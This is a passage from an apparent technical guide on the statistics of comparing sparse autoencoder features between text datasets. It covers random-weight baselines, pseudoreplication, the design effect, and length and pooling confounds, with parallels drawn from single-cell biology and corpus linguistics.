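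The two checks test different null hypotheses. Shuffling the labels keeps the model but breaks the link between documents and datasets, so the null is that A and B come from the same source. Randomising the weights keeps the documents and their labels but destroys whatever the model learned, so the null is that an untrained network of the same design would give an equally large result. A researcher who only wants to describe how two chatbots differ needs just the first check, while one who claims that the model has *learned* a concept needs both.

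SAEs seem to be especially prone to this. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomly weighted versions of the same models. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 sampled features per SAE, then used the label to predict where the feature was active. In many settings the labels predicted about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The score does measure something, because predictions were close to chance when the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token. But features from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, and unlike those from the trained models, they didn't become more varied in later layers. One explanation they suggest for the similar scores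 is that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network largely preserves. A good label is therefore no evidence that a feature reflects anything the model learned, especially if the feature responds to a single word.

Comparing a model with random-weight versions of itself can change a conclusion. Méloux and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on each layer of the pretrained BERT and of 20 versions with random weights, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the pretrained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than the random networks. For identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks. The negative result on sentiment deserves some caution, because with 20 random networks the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. A layer has to beat all 20 to count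 as significant, and after a correction for the number of layers, no layer could pass.

Running this check on a contrast takes more work than shuffling labels, because the researcher has to train a new SAE. The existing one fits the trained model's activations and is of little use on a random network. The new SAE's features won't correspond one-to-one to the old ones, so the researcher can compare only overall results, such as the largest Cohen's d or the number of features that pass the permutation threshold.

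## What counts as one independent observation?

The standard errors and label shuffles so far assume that documents are independent, meaning that one document's value for a feature gives no information about another's. Many datasets break this assumption. A researcher who needs 1,000 responses may write 100 prompts and sample ten responses to each. If a prompt asks for a packing list, nearly all of its responses will contain bullet points, so the tenth response adds little information to the first nine.

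Tokens from the same document aren't independent observations either, because they share a topic, a language and an author. The same is true of prompts made by filling in the same template with different words, because they share the template's wording and usually its task.

Pseudoreplication means treating related observations as if they were independent. In some fields of biology, more than half of published experiments have this problem, according to *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (Lazic, Mellor and colleagues, 2020). For language models, *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of analysing 1,000 completions from one model as if they came from 1,000 people. The measured difference between the datasets can still be right on average, but its standard error is too small. Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections don't fix this, because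 they assume the p-values are valid.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, measures how alike the answers to one prompt are:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between prompts and $\sigma_w^2$ is the variance among answers to the same prompt. If $\rho$ is 0, answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts. If $\rho$ is 1, all the answers to a prompt have the same value.

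The average of $m$ independent answers has variance $\sigma^2/m$. When each pair of answers has correlation $\rho$, the $m(m-1)$ pairwise terms no longer cancel out:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{1}{m^2}\left[m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The last bracket is the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to the survey statistician Kish. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 answers therefore carry as much information as about 182 independent ones (1,000/5.5), and the true standard error is √5.5 ≈ 2.35 times the naive one.

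A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored the same responses to 29 questions 50 times, and 55% of the variance in scores lay between questions. Correlations will vary more across SAE features. A chess feature probably has a correlation near 1, because the prompt determines whether the answer is about chess, while a feature for a minor word choice could have one close to 0.

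In the running example, the bulleted-list feature's gap of 10 percentage points had a p-value of about 0.000006, assuming independent documents. Suppose instead that each dataset holds ten answers to each of 100 prompts, with different prompts in A and B and a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt. The same gap is then 1.9 standard errors instead of 4.5, and the p-value rises to about 0.05. Around 3,500 of the 65,536 features would have a p-value at least that low by chance.

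If every feature had this correlation and none truly differed, the naive analysis would give about 40% of them a p-value below 0.05. That is about 26,000 features instead of the expected 3,277, and about 2,300 would pass a Bonferroni correction.

Collecting more answers to the same 100 prompts adds little, because even infinitely many would count as no more than 200 independent answers (100/0.5). The same 1,000 answers would count as 667 independent answers if they came from 500 prompts, and as 1,000 if each had its own prompt. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends basing sample size on the number of independent units, such as distinct prompt conditions.

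A small correlation within groups can bias the standard error as much as a large one if the groups are big. If documents have 500 tokens and the correlation between tokens in the same document is only 0.05, the design effect is about 26, so a test that treats each token as an independent observation has a standard error about five times too small. Pooling each document to one number avoids this error.

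In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) measured the effect on real benchmarks with Anthropic models. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage made the standard error 3.05 times as large, so the questions gave about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, which has three or four questions per passage.

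### Thousands of cells from a few donors

Biologists ran into this problem when they began measuring gene activity in single cells. An experiment might compare thousands of cells from five patients with thousands from five healthy people. Cells from one donor share that donor's genes and environment, yet many researchers treated each cell as an independent observation in their statistical tests.

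Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, simulated genes that did not differ between two groups. They based the variation within and between donors on real pancreas cells and ran each combination of donor and cell numbers 250,000 times. A sound test should give a p-value below 0.05 in 5% of runs.

| Method | 5 donors per group, 50 cells each | 5 donors, 500 cells | 40 donors, 50 cells | 40 donors, 500 cells |
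|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every cell independent | 56% | 86% | 56% | 89% |
| Same, after "batch correction" for donor | 64% | 80% | 60% | 86% |
| Same model with a donor effect | 6.9% | 6.5% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| Average within donor, then test | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Sum within donor, then test | 3.5% | 2.6% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

More cells per donor made the cell-level test worse, and adding donors did not fix it. The design effect predicts this because it depends on the size of the groups, not their number. Another, simpler cell-level test in the study had a false positive rate of 34% at 50 cells per donor, which a within-donor correlation of 0.066 would explain. With that correlation, the formula predicts a rate of 74% at 500 cells per donor, close to the simulated rate of about 71%.

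Batch correction failed because it removed the differences between donors while the test still treated each cell as independent. This left even less information for estimating how much donors vary.

*Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 single-cell methods on real data, using 18 datasets in which a laboratory had measured the same kind of cells both singly and in bulk. The six methods that best reproduced the bulk results all combined the cells of each replicate (a separate animal or donor) before testing.

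Squair and colleagues then applied the same combining step to random groups of cells, ignoring which replicate each cell came from, and the advantage disappeared. Combining cells is only useful if it preserves the differences between replicates, because the test uses those differences to estimate how much a gene varies without any treatment.

They also ran a null comparison, randomly splitting the untreated samples into "treatment" and "control" groups in 14 datasets with at least six such samples. Cell-level methods produced a systematic excess of false positives, including hundreds of differing genes in one dataset of blood cells. These false discoveries were linked to hundreds of entries in the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of what genes do, so a biologist could easily have come up with an explanation for them. A researcher could just as easily use SAE labels to explain false differences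 between features.

The falsely flagged genes were mostly those that varied most between replicates. Something similar should happen with features, so pseudoreplication should change how features are ranked as well as how many are flagged. If one dataset includes two more prompts about chess, twenty answers will activate the chess feature, and a naive test will count them as twenty separate pieces of evidence.

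In a simulation by Squair and colleagues, adding replicates reduced the number of false discoveries, while in Zimmerman and colleagues' table the error rate stayed flat or rose. The reduction is harder to reconcile with the design effect, which would fall only if each replicate contributed fewer cells. In both studies, adding cells made the problem worse.

Squair and colleagues compared injured and uninjured mouse spinal cords using two tests, one on combined cells and one on individual cells. They then used a separate laboratory method to check 19 genes that only one of the tests had flagged. It confirmed five of the six genes from the test on combined cells and three of the thirteen from the test on individual cells.

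### Pseudobulk or mixed models

Biologists call the combining step pseudobulk. For each donor, they sum (or average) a gene's counts over all the cells of one type, and then they compare donors using these totals or averages. If a study has 5,000 cells from ten donors, five in each group, the test for each gene compares five numbers with five others.

The alternative is a mixed model, which keeps every cell and estimates the two kinds of variation separately. In its simplest form, the value for cell $j$ of donor $i$ is

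$$y_{ij} = \mu + \beta g_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for patients and 0 for controls, $u_i$ is a random shift shared by all of the donor's cells, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the variation of the single cell. The test asks whether $\beta$ differs from zero given how much the $u_i$ vary.

Zimmerman and colleagues recommended mixed models. They considered pseudobulk too conservative because its false positive rate was below the intended 5%, and they expected it to miss more real differences. Murphy and Skene (2022), in *A balanced measure shows superior performance of pseudobulk methods*, reran the simulation with some genes that truly differed. When they set every method's cut-off to give 5% false positives, pseudobulk averaging within donors found over 90% of the real differences, more than any other method.

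In a published reply, Zimmerman, Evans and Langefeld (2022) pointed out that a researcher with real data does not know which cut-off gives a conservative test exactly 5% false positives. They also noted that the variance of a mixed model's estimate is mathematically no larger than pseudobulk's, and that the two are equal if every donor contributes the same number of cells. They accepted that the difference in power is small in practice.

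Other comparisons lean towards pseudobulk. *Benchmarking methods for detecting differential states between conditions* tested 18 methods and found that both approaches reduce false discoveries, with pseudobulk somewhat ahead. Squair and colleagues found that mixed models performed about as well as pseudobulk on 500 or more cells, but the best mixed models took an average of 13.5 hours per cell type even on reduced datasets, while pseudobulk took minutes. *Kernel-based testing for single-cell differential analysis* argues that using bulk measurements as the truth favours pseudobulk, because bulk and pseudobulk both detect only differences in averages. That is a fair criticism of the ranking on the 18 datasets, but it doesn't affect the random splits, where there was no difference of any kind to find.

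The choice matters most when data are scarce. *Temporal single-cell atlas of full-length Huntington's disease mouse model* applied both approaches to the same mice. The two approaches' estimates of how much genes differed correlated at 0.9 or higher for cell types with many cells, but only at 0.31 to 0.56 for one rare type of neuron.

For SAE features, averaging over the answers to each prompt looks like a better default than a mixed model. The researcher decides how many answers to sample, so the groups can be equal in size, and the mixed model then loses its theoretical advantage. Fitting one for each of 65,536 features is also a lot of work. Mixed models make more sense for existing text, where one author may have written two documents and another two hundred. A permutation test that shuffles whole prompts can provide the unknown cut-off.

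### Words in texts

An even closer parallel is the comparison of text collections in linguistics. A standard way to find the words that men use more than women do, for example, is to count each word in each group's texts and run a chi-squared test on the totals, which treats every word as an independent draw.

*Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) compares how often the name "Matilda" appears in books by men and by women, using 409 works of British fiction. The name appears 408 times in the men's books and 169 times in the women's, and a chi-squared test, which treats each word as an independent observation, gives a p-value below 0.0001. But all 408 uses by men come from a single book. Tests that treat each text as one observation give p-values between 0.19 and 0.78.

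They then randomly divided 400 texts into two sets of 200, repeating this 500 times and testing 3,302 words each time. Since the sets differed only by chance, each word's p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values were uneven for 58% of words under the chi-squared test and 65% under the log-likelihood test, another common test on pooled counts. Under three tests that used whole texts, they were uneven for between 3.6% and 4.8% of words, all of which were infrequent and unevenly spread across texts.

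When Lijffijt and colleagues randomly assigned individual words, rather than whole texts, to the two sets, the pooled tests no longer gave too many small p-values, except for 3.9% of words under log-likelihood. The grouping of words into texts had therefore caused the excess of small p-values.

The false findings looked plausible. In the chi-squared test, men significantly overused "back", "down", "out" and "up", which could suggest an interest in spatial orientation. A bootstrap that resampled whole texts did not find this overuse significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Lijffijt and colleagues also warn that a stricter cut-off can't repair the pooled tests, because the error differs from word to word and changes the ranking.

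According to Mildenberger (2023), in *Assessing keyness using permutation tests*, linguists know that words are spread unevenly across documents, but keyword studies routinely ignore this. A feature comparison that totals activations over all the tokens in a dataset makes the same mistake, so one long document about Matilda could put a Matilda feature at the top of the ranking.

### Choosing the unit

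What counts as one independent observation depends on the claim. If the claim is that chatbot A uses more lists than chatbot B on a specific set of 100 prompts, then the prompts are fixed, only the sampling of answers is random, and each answer is an independent draw given its prompt. But researchers usually want to generalize to similar prompts they did not write, and then each prompt is one observation. If the 100 prompts came from five templates and the claim covers tasks in general, each template is one observation, so there are five.

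Treating something as fixed when it is a sample is the "fixed-effect fallacy", a term that *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) borrows from experimental psychology. Writing down how the data were produced is a practical way to avoid it. *Single-cell differential expression analysis between conditions within nested settings* describes single-cell data as a two-stage sample, first of tissue specimens and then of cells, and counts the specimens as the independent units. *GYROval* cites work by Abadie and others for the point that how researchers sampled the data and assigned the conditions determines the clusters, and that correlation within groups is not enough by itself.

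Once the unit is clear, the simplest analysis is to average the values within each unit. Ten yes-or-no values for a prompt become one share between 0 and 1, and the standard error comes from how much the 100 shares vary. This avoids estimating $\rho$, because the variation between prompts already includes its effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) computes its statistics this way, first within each prompt and then across prompts. It calculates that counting rows instead would have inflated the effective sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold. The paper discloses that one of its analyses does use rows as the unit, with 195 rows from 75 prompts.

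Researchers who want to keep the individual answers can use a clustered standard error. For each prompt $c$, they add up how far its answers lie above or below the overall average, which gives a total $D_c$. When there are many answers, Miller's formula for the standard error of an average over $n$ of them comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If the answers to a prompt tend to lie on the same side of the average, their deviations add up instead of cancelling out, and the standard error grows.

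This needs a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum and reports that a nominal 5% test has an error rate of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. In Zimmerman and colleagues' simulation, a related method had error rates of 10% to 11% with five donors per group and about 5.5% with 40. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same point about small language-model evaluations and proposes a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

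Resampling also has to treat each prompt as a unit. A cluster bootstrap, available in software such as *evalci* (2026), draws 100 prompts with replacement, takes all ten answers to each, recomputes the scores and repeats. In Carlson's version, which gives documents random weights, all answers to one prompt would share a weight. A permutation test should move all ten answers to a prompt together.

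The same goes for the null comparison. If a researcher assigns 1,000 answers individually to random halves, nearly every prompt ends up in both halves, and the halves look far more alike than two sets of answers to different prompts would. This makes the gaps in the null comparison too small, so the real contrast looks more impressive than it should. For the same reason, Lijffijt and colleagues' pooled tests looked much better when the researchers shuffled individual words.

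Often both chatbots answer the same prompts, as in Jiang and colleagues' study of Grok-4. Each prompt then affects both chatbots' answers, so Miller recommends analysing the difference within each prompt. If the two chatbots' averages per prompt vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference compared with treating the two sets as unrelated. With shared prompts and one answer each, a naive standard error that ignores the pairing is therefore usually too large, and using it discards evidence. The matching permutation test flips a coin for each prompt and swaps A's answers with B's on heads.

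All of this still treats the prompts or texts as a random sample from some population. Koplenig (2019), in *A non-parametric significance test to compare corpora*, argues that classical significance tests are inappropriate for collections of text because nobody drew them at random. Miller handles this for benchmarks by imagining a larger unseen population from which the questions came. For 100 prompts that one person wrote in an afternoon, that population is something like "other prompts this person might have written", which is too narrow to support most claims people would want to make.

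### When each dataset has one source

If a study compares many cells from one patient with many from one healthy person, it has only one independent observation in each group. Biologists call it simple pseudoreplication to present the result as an effect of the disease. Zimmerman and colleagues note that such data contain no information on how much people differ from each other, so no statistical method can correct the problem. A better analysis can fix sacrificial pseudoreplication, where there are several donors but the test ignores which donor each cell came from.

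Many feature comparisons use only one source per side. Comparing a thousand medical texts from one website with a thousand legal texts from another can show that the websites differ, but not that medical and legal writing do, because any two websites would probably produce a long list of significant features. Adding more pages from the same two sites would only make the list longer.

Comparisons of models have the same limit. With enough prompts, a researcher can show that chatbot A behaves differently from chatbot B, and that suffices for an audit of those two products. But if the researcher attributes the difference to how the makers trained them, the claim is about training methods, and there is only one model for each method. Kempf and colleagues' model fine-tuned on risky financial advice likewise comes from a single training run, and another run on the same data might change somewhat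 different features.

Adding even a few sources can greatly lower the smallest p-value a test can reach. With three fine-tuned models and three controls, there are 20 ways to divide the six into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value in a one-sided permutation test is 0.05. With five of each, there are 252 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is about 0.004. If a study can collect 10,000 responses, taking 1,000 from each of ten models would support a much broader claim about the training method than taking 5,000 from each of two.

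## How does text length change which features are flagged?

If the documents in dataset B are longer than those in dataset A, most features have more chances to fire on a B document. Length is then a confound that can produce differences even if both datasets have the same mix of content. Corrections for multiple comparisons and dependent samples don't remove this confound.

### The effect under maximum pooling

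Suppose a feature fires on each token with probability $p$, independently of the other tokens. It stays silent on all $L$ tokens of a document with probability $(1-p)^L$, so the probability that the document's maximum is above zero is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^L$$

Boureau, Ponce and LeCun derived the same formula for image recognition in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition* (2010), taking the maximum over image patches instead of tokens. With $p = 0.001$, the feature appears in 9.5% of documents with 100 tokens and 39% of documents with 500. With 1,000 documents of each length, this gap of 30 percentage points is more than 16 standard errors, above the Bonferroni threshold of 4.9.

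| Share of tokens on which the feature fires | Appears in 100-token documents | Appears in 500-token documents | Difference (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39.4% | 29.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.4% | 33.0% | 86.5% | 53.5 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 99.3% | 35.9 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Ranking features by difference would put those that fire about once every 250 tokens at the top, while ranking by ratio would put the rarest there. Text length would not cause very common features to be flagged, because they appear in every document regardless of its length. In the Llama SAE that Jiang and colleagues used, the average feature fires on about 0.18% of tokens. A feature with that rate would appear in 17% of the short documents and 60% of the long ones.

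Much smaller differences in length also matter. If A's documents have 250 tokens and B's have 300, the largest gap is 6.7 percentage points. Every feature that fires on between one in 1,300 and one in 100 tokens would exceed the 0.03 cut-off that Jiang and colleagues used.

Text length also affects common features if the analysis keeps the pooled value instead of recording only whether it is above zero. A feature that fires on 10% of tokens fires about 10 times in a short document and 50 times in a long one. If its active values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the maximum averages 2.9 over 10 firings and 4.5 over 50, a Cohen's d of about 1.2.

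### Bursts of activation

Real features don't fire independently from token to token, since a passage about chess can activate a chess feature many times in a row. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) measured how strongly a model's activation still points along a feature's direction some tokens after the feature fires. In two small language models, this signal stayed elevated for a time that varied widely between features. It faded faster in text they assembled from sentences of unrelated documents, so some of the persistence comes from the document as a whole. This is indirect evidence that features fire in bursts, because the study measured the model's activation rather than later firings of the same feature.

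Suppose the feature with $p = 0.001$ fires in bursts of ten tokens. A burst then starts on only one token in 10,000, and the formula gives 1.0% for short documents and 4.9% for long ones, a gap of 4 points instead of 30. Bursts widen the gap for common features. A feature that fires independently on 4% of tokens appears in 98% of the short documents and nearly all the long ones, but in bursts of ten it appears in 33% and 87%. So bursts change which features length affects most. Length has no effect only if a feature is active either throughout a document or not at all, as a feature for the document's language might be.

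### What the other pooling methods do

If a feature fires at a constant rate, mean pooling makes its expected average over a document independent of length. Boureau and colleagues show that only the variance depends on length, in inverse proportion to the number of tokens. Any difference in means between A and B is then due to chance.

This protection disappears if the researcher converts the averages into firing frequencies, because a document's mean is above zero exactly when its maximum is. Length also affects the AUC. For the feature with $p = 0.001$, both datasets have the same average, but the AUC is 0.63 in favour of the longer documents because more of the short ones have a value of zero.

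Mean pooling also dilutes brief signals. Suppose two chatbots each apologise once per response, and the apology feature fires on one token with a value of 20. Its mean is 0.2 in a 100-token response and 0.04 in a 500-token response, so the chatbot with shorter responses seems to apologise five times as much. Maximum pooling correctly shows no difference. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) proves a related result for classifiers that detect hallucinations. When few tokens carry a feature, mean pooling weakens the training signal roughly in proportion to those tokens' share of the text, while maximum pooling does not.

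Sum pooling adds up a feature's activations, so if the average activation per token stays constant, the sum grows in proportion to text length. *Feature-Level Insights into Artificial Text Detection with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kuznetsov, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2025) used sums to tell AI-written text from human text, in a dataset where some older models wrote much shorter texts than the rest. Last-token pooling uses one token per document, so activations don't add up with length, but the value depends on what that token is and how much text comes before it.

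A feature's maximum activation shows whether a text has a property at all, the mean shows what proportion of the text has it, and the sum shows how much of it the text contains in total.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) compares the features of an ordinary SAE with those of an SAE trained on activations averaged over one turn of a conversation. A language model read the feature labels for a text and tried to pick that text out of ten. It succeeded 95.0% of the time with maximum pooling, 87.0% with sums and 73.9% with the turn-averaged SAE. But when asked which labels described the text more completely, it chose the turn-averaged ones over the maximum-pooled ones 79.7% of the time. Maximum pooling seems to bring out distinctive details, which makes it less helpful for describing a dataset.

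A turn-averaged SAE has the same budget of active features for a turn of any length, which is useful when comparing texts of different lengths. However, it has to be trained as a new SAE, because an ordinary one reconstructed the averaged activations with an error of 0.355, compared with 0.162 for single tokens.

### Features that track position

Some features respond to a token's position in the text. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied features that are active on more than 10% of tokens in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They ran 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens through the model and measured how strongly the model's activation pointed along each feature's direction. They then computed the rank correlation of this value with the token's distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They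 classed features with a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 as position features.

Features that track the start of a sentence or paragraph were prominent before layer 10, while features that track the start of the whole text appeared throughout the model. The paragraph features did not respond to extra newlines inserted for formatting, so they seem to track real paragraph breaks.

No pooling method corrects for features that depend on position. A feature that is active only after token 300 never fires in a 100-token document but always fires in a 500-token one. Its mean and last-token value are also higher in the longer document. The study covers only very common features, so rarer ones may also depend on position.

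The model's activations also change as a text goes on. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of dimensions needed to describe them rises steadily with position. It also found that the previous 500 tokens could predict up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. The activation at the last token of a long document therefore differs from that of a short one, even if both tokens are full stops.

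Cutting documents at a maximum length reduces the difference in length between datasets, but only documents over the limit lose their endings. A feature for closing remarks will therefore seem rarer in the dataset with more long documents. Leaving out long documents avoids this but limits the comparison to shorter ones. Jiang and colleagues chose texts below 2,048 tokens because their software accepted no more, so their results describe texts below that length.

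Padding can also distort the comparison. To process several documents at once, software adds filler tokens to the shorter ones until all have the same length. If pooling includes these tokens, a feature that responds to filler will fire on the shorter documents, mean pooling will divide by the wrong length, and last-token pooling may select a filler token instead of the last token of text.

### Sequencing depth and gene length

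Biologists measure gene activity by counting reads, which are short sequenced fragments of RNA that software matches to genes. A sample's total number of reads, called its sequencing depth, corresponds to the number of tokens in a document. Doubling the depth roughly doubles the reads for every gene and makes the sample more likely to contain at least one read from a rare gene. Biologists therefore adjust for depth, most simply by dividing each count by the total, much like mean pooling.

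The length of the gene's RNA transcript matters too, because a longer transcript breaks into more fragments. Oshlack and Wakefield (2009), in *Transcript length bias in RNA-seq data confounds systems biology*, use a simple model in which a gene's count has a Poisson distribution, so its variance equals its mean. If two samples of equal depth contain $N_1$ and $N_2$ copies of a transcript of length $L$, the expected difference in counts divided by its standard error is

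$$\frac{cL(N_1-N_2)}{\sqrt{cL(N_1+N_2)}} = \sqrt{cL}\;\frac{N_1-N_2}{\sqrt{N_1+N_2}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The evidence for a difference grows with the square root of length. Dividing the counts by $L$ shrinks the difference and its standard error equally, so the bias remains. In three published datasets, tests flagged a larger share of long genes than of short ones. Microarrays, an older technology that measures each gene with fixed probes, showed little or no such trend.

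A gene's transcript length is the same in both groups, so it is not equivalent to document length, which can differ between datasets. *RNA-Seq for Plant Pathogenic Bacteria* points out that transcript length matters less when comparing one gene between treatments than when comparing sets of genes. Longer transcripts make a real difference easier to detect, whereas a difference in document length can create a spurious one. Transcript length is more like how often a feature fires, since common features also provide more evidence.

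This becomes a problem when researchers group the flagged genes or features into themes. *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young, Wakefield and colleagues, 2010) corrects for it with a method called goseq, which fits a curve for how a gene's chance of being flagged rises with its length, then compares each category of genes with random sets drawn according to that curve. In data from prostate cancer cells, the correction changed 8 of the top 25 categories. *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression* (Mi, Di and colleagues, 2012) instead includes transcript length as a variable in a regression.

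The size of the bias varies, and *RNA-Seq for Plant Pathogenic Bacteria* found no substantial correlation with length in its own dataset. Still, anyone who asks a language model to summarise the top 200 features could also ask it to summarise random sets of features with similar firing rates, to see which themes come up regardless of the contrast.

### When a rise in some features lowers the rest

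Dividing by the total can create false differences of its own. Robinson and Oshlack (2010), in *A scaling normalization method for differential expression analysis of RNA-seq data*, imagine two samples, A and B, with the same total number of reads. Every gene active in B is equally active in A, but A also has an equal number of other active genes. A's reads are spread over twice as many genes, so each shared gene gets half as many reads in A and appears less active there.

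Their solution is to estimate a size factor, a number that rescales a sample's total. For each gene $g$ with count $Y$ in samples $k$ and $r$, which have totals $N_k$ and $N_r$, they compute the log ratio

$$M_g = \log_2\frac{Y_{gk}/N_k}{Y_{gr}/N_r}$$

They discard the highest and lowest 30% of these ratios, along with the 5% of genes at each extreme of overall activity. The weighted average of the rest, called the trimmed mean of M-values (TMM), is the logarithm of the factor. *In Papyro Comparison of TMM (edgeR), RLE (DESeq2), and MRN Normalization Methods* notes that trimming 50% from each end would leave the median, a simpler option for a quick check.

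In a comparison of liver and kidney, a small set of very active liver genes took up many of the liver's reads. When each count was divided by the total number of reads, 77% of the flagged genes were more active in the kidney. With TMM, this fell to 53%. TMM assumes that most genes do not change, and in simulations it tolerated up to about 30% of genes changing in one direction.

An SAE that keeps exactly $k$ features per token has a similar constraint. Suppose $k$ is 100, and 20 formatting features fire on every token in A but never in B. The other features share 80 places per token in A instead of 100, so on average they fire 20% less often in A than in B.

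A single size factor would not correct this. In sequencing, every unchanged gene loses roughly the same proportion of its reads, but the SAE drops the weakest activations first, so strong features may lose nothing while borderline ones disappear. The effect could be larger for late tokens, because the activations that Lubana and colleagues describe become more complex with position while the SAE's budget stays the same.

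The extent of this problem depends on the SAE's design. If each feature has its own threshold, as in the SAEs that Sun and colleagues studied, one feature does not directly displace another. BatchTopK, as Luo and colleagues explain, limits the total number of activations across a batch of tokens, so the number of active features can vary between tokens. If the software also uses this rule during analysis, a document's active features can depend on the other documents in its batch.

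The liver and kidney result suggests a simple check for any contrast. If far more than half of the features are higher in the same dataset, a general cause such as length is more likely than thousands of separate differences in content.

### Remedies and their costs

**Matching** pairs each document in A with one of similar length in B and discards the rest. It is easy to explain and works with any score, but the researcher has to match the whole distribution of lengths, not just the average. If all documents in A have 300 tokens, while half of those in B have 50 and half have 550, the average lengths are equal, but a feature that fires on 0.4% of tokens appears in 70% of documents in A and 54% in B. The matched documents also become unrepresentative when the datasets' lengths barely overlap. In Kempf and colleagues' comparison with the sevenfold difference in length, the pairs would consist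 mostly of unusually long answers from one model and unusually short ones from the other.

**Equal-length windows** keep more documents. Oshlack and Wakefield suggested them for genes but warned that they discard data and reduce power to that of the shortest genes. Taking the first 100 tokens of every document also equalises position, but it compares the opening of a long answer with the whole of a short one. Windows from later in a document have different positions, and their activations may reflect earlier text. When *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) joined four unrelated texts, some features of its specially trained SAE kept firing in later texts where they did not belong. Running the model on each window separately prevents this but removes context that may be needed to interpret the text.

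Boureau and colleagues' formula can standardise text length without discarding tokens. The researcher computes the share $r$ of a document's tokens on which a feature fires, then estimates the feature's chance of appearing in 100 tokens as $1-(1-r)^{100}$. In image recognition, a similar transformation achieved 42% accuracy on 101 types of object, compared with at most 33% for ordinary pooling of a whole image. For the feature with $p = 0.001$, the formula reduces the gap between short and long documents from 30 points to 2.5. Some gap remains because $r$ is a noisy estimate in a short document.

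A **regression with an exposure term** uses all the documents and follows directly from the formula for maximum pooling. Rearranging that formula gives

$$\log\bigl(-\log(1-P_i)\bigr) = \log L_i + \alpha + \beta g_i$$

where $g_i$ is 1 for documents in A and 0 for those in B. The exposure term, $\log L_i$, accounts for the number of chances the feature had to fire. If length is the only difference, $\beta$ is zero. Robinson and Oshlack use the same device to put size factors into a Poisson model of counts.

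Bursts mainly lower the rate, so they do not invalidate this model. But the model fails for a feature that fires once per document whatever the length, such as one for greetings. Estimating a coefficient for $\log L_i$ instead of fixing it at 1 helps, as long as the datasets overlap in length. If every document in B is longer than every document in A, no regression can separate the effect of length from the effect of dataset without assuming how length affects firing.

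**Stratification** divides the documents into length bands, compares A with B inside each band, and averages the results. It needs no formula for the effect of length. Wide bands leave some of the length difference between A and B in place, while narrow ones may contain too few documents. Guo and colleagues also group prompts by length.

Researchers can also compare long and short texts to find the features that length affects. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared the longest and shortest 10% of human-written texts in each subject area, listed the ten features that differed most, and kept those that made the list in every area. This left only one or two features per layer, none of them among the best at detecting AI text. That is mildly reassuring about their detector, but the test is so strict that it can miss features that depend heavily on length.

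The regression or length bands seem the best starting point for most contrasts because they use most of the data. Matching is a useful second check when the datasets' text lengths overlap well.

### When length is part of the difference

All these adjustments assume that length is a nuisance, which is reasonable if one dataset's texts are longer because of a different word limit. But a chatbot's responses may be longer because of the property that the researcher wants to find.

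Suppose two chatbots, A and B, give the same 100-token answers, but B adds an 80-token paragraph of caveats to the end of 60% of them. A feature for caveats fires on 60% of B's responses and none of A's. If the researcher matches responses on length, only B's 100-token responses remain. None of these has caveats, so the real difference of 60 percentage points disappears. Cutting every response to its first 100 tokens also removes the difference. Comparing responses within length bands doesn't recover it, because the longer band contains no responses from A.

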